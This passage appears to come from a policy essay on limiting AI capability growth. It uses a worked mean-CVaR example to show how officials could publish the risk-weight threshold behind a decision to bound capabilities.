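Officials who used these powers would still be trading benefits against the tail. Suppose a bound on capability growth would lower the average benefit by 15 points, through delayed cures and slower economic growth, and improve CVaR by 10. Under a mean-CVaR score, the bound makes sense only if λ is above 0.6. The agency could publish this threshold with the order, so that people who think 0.6 is too cautious, or not cautious enough, would know which weight they were disputing.
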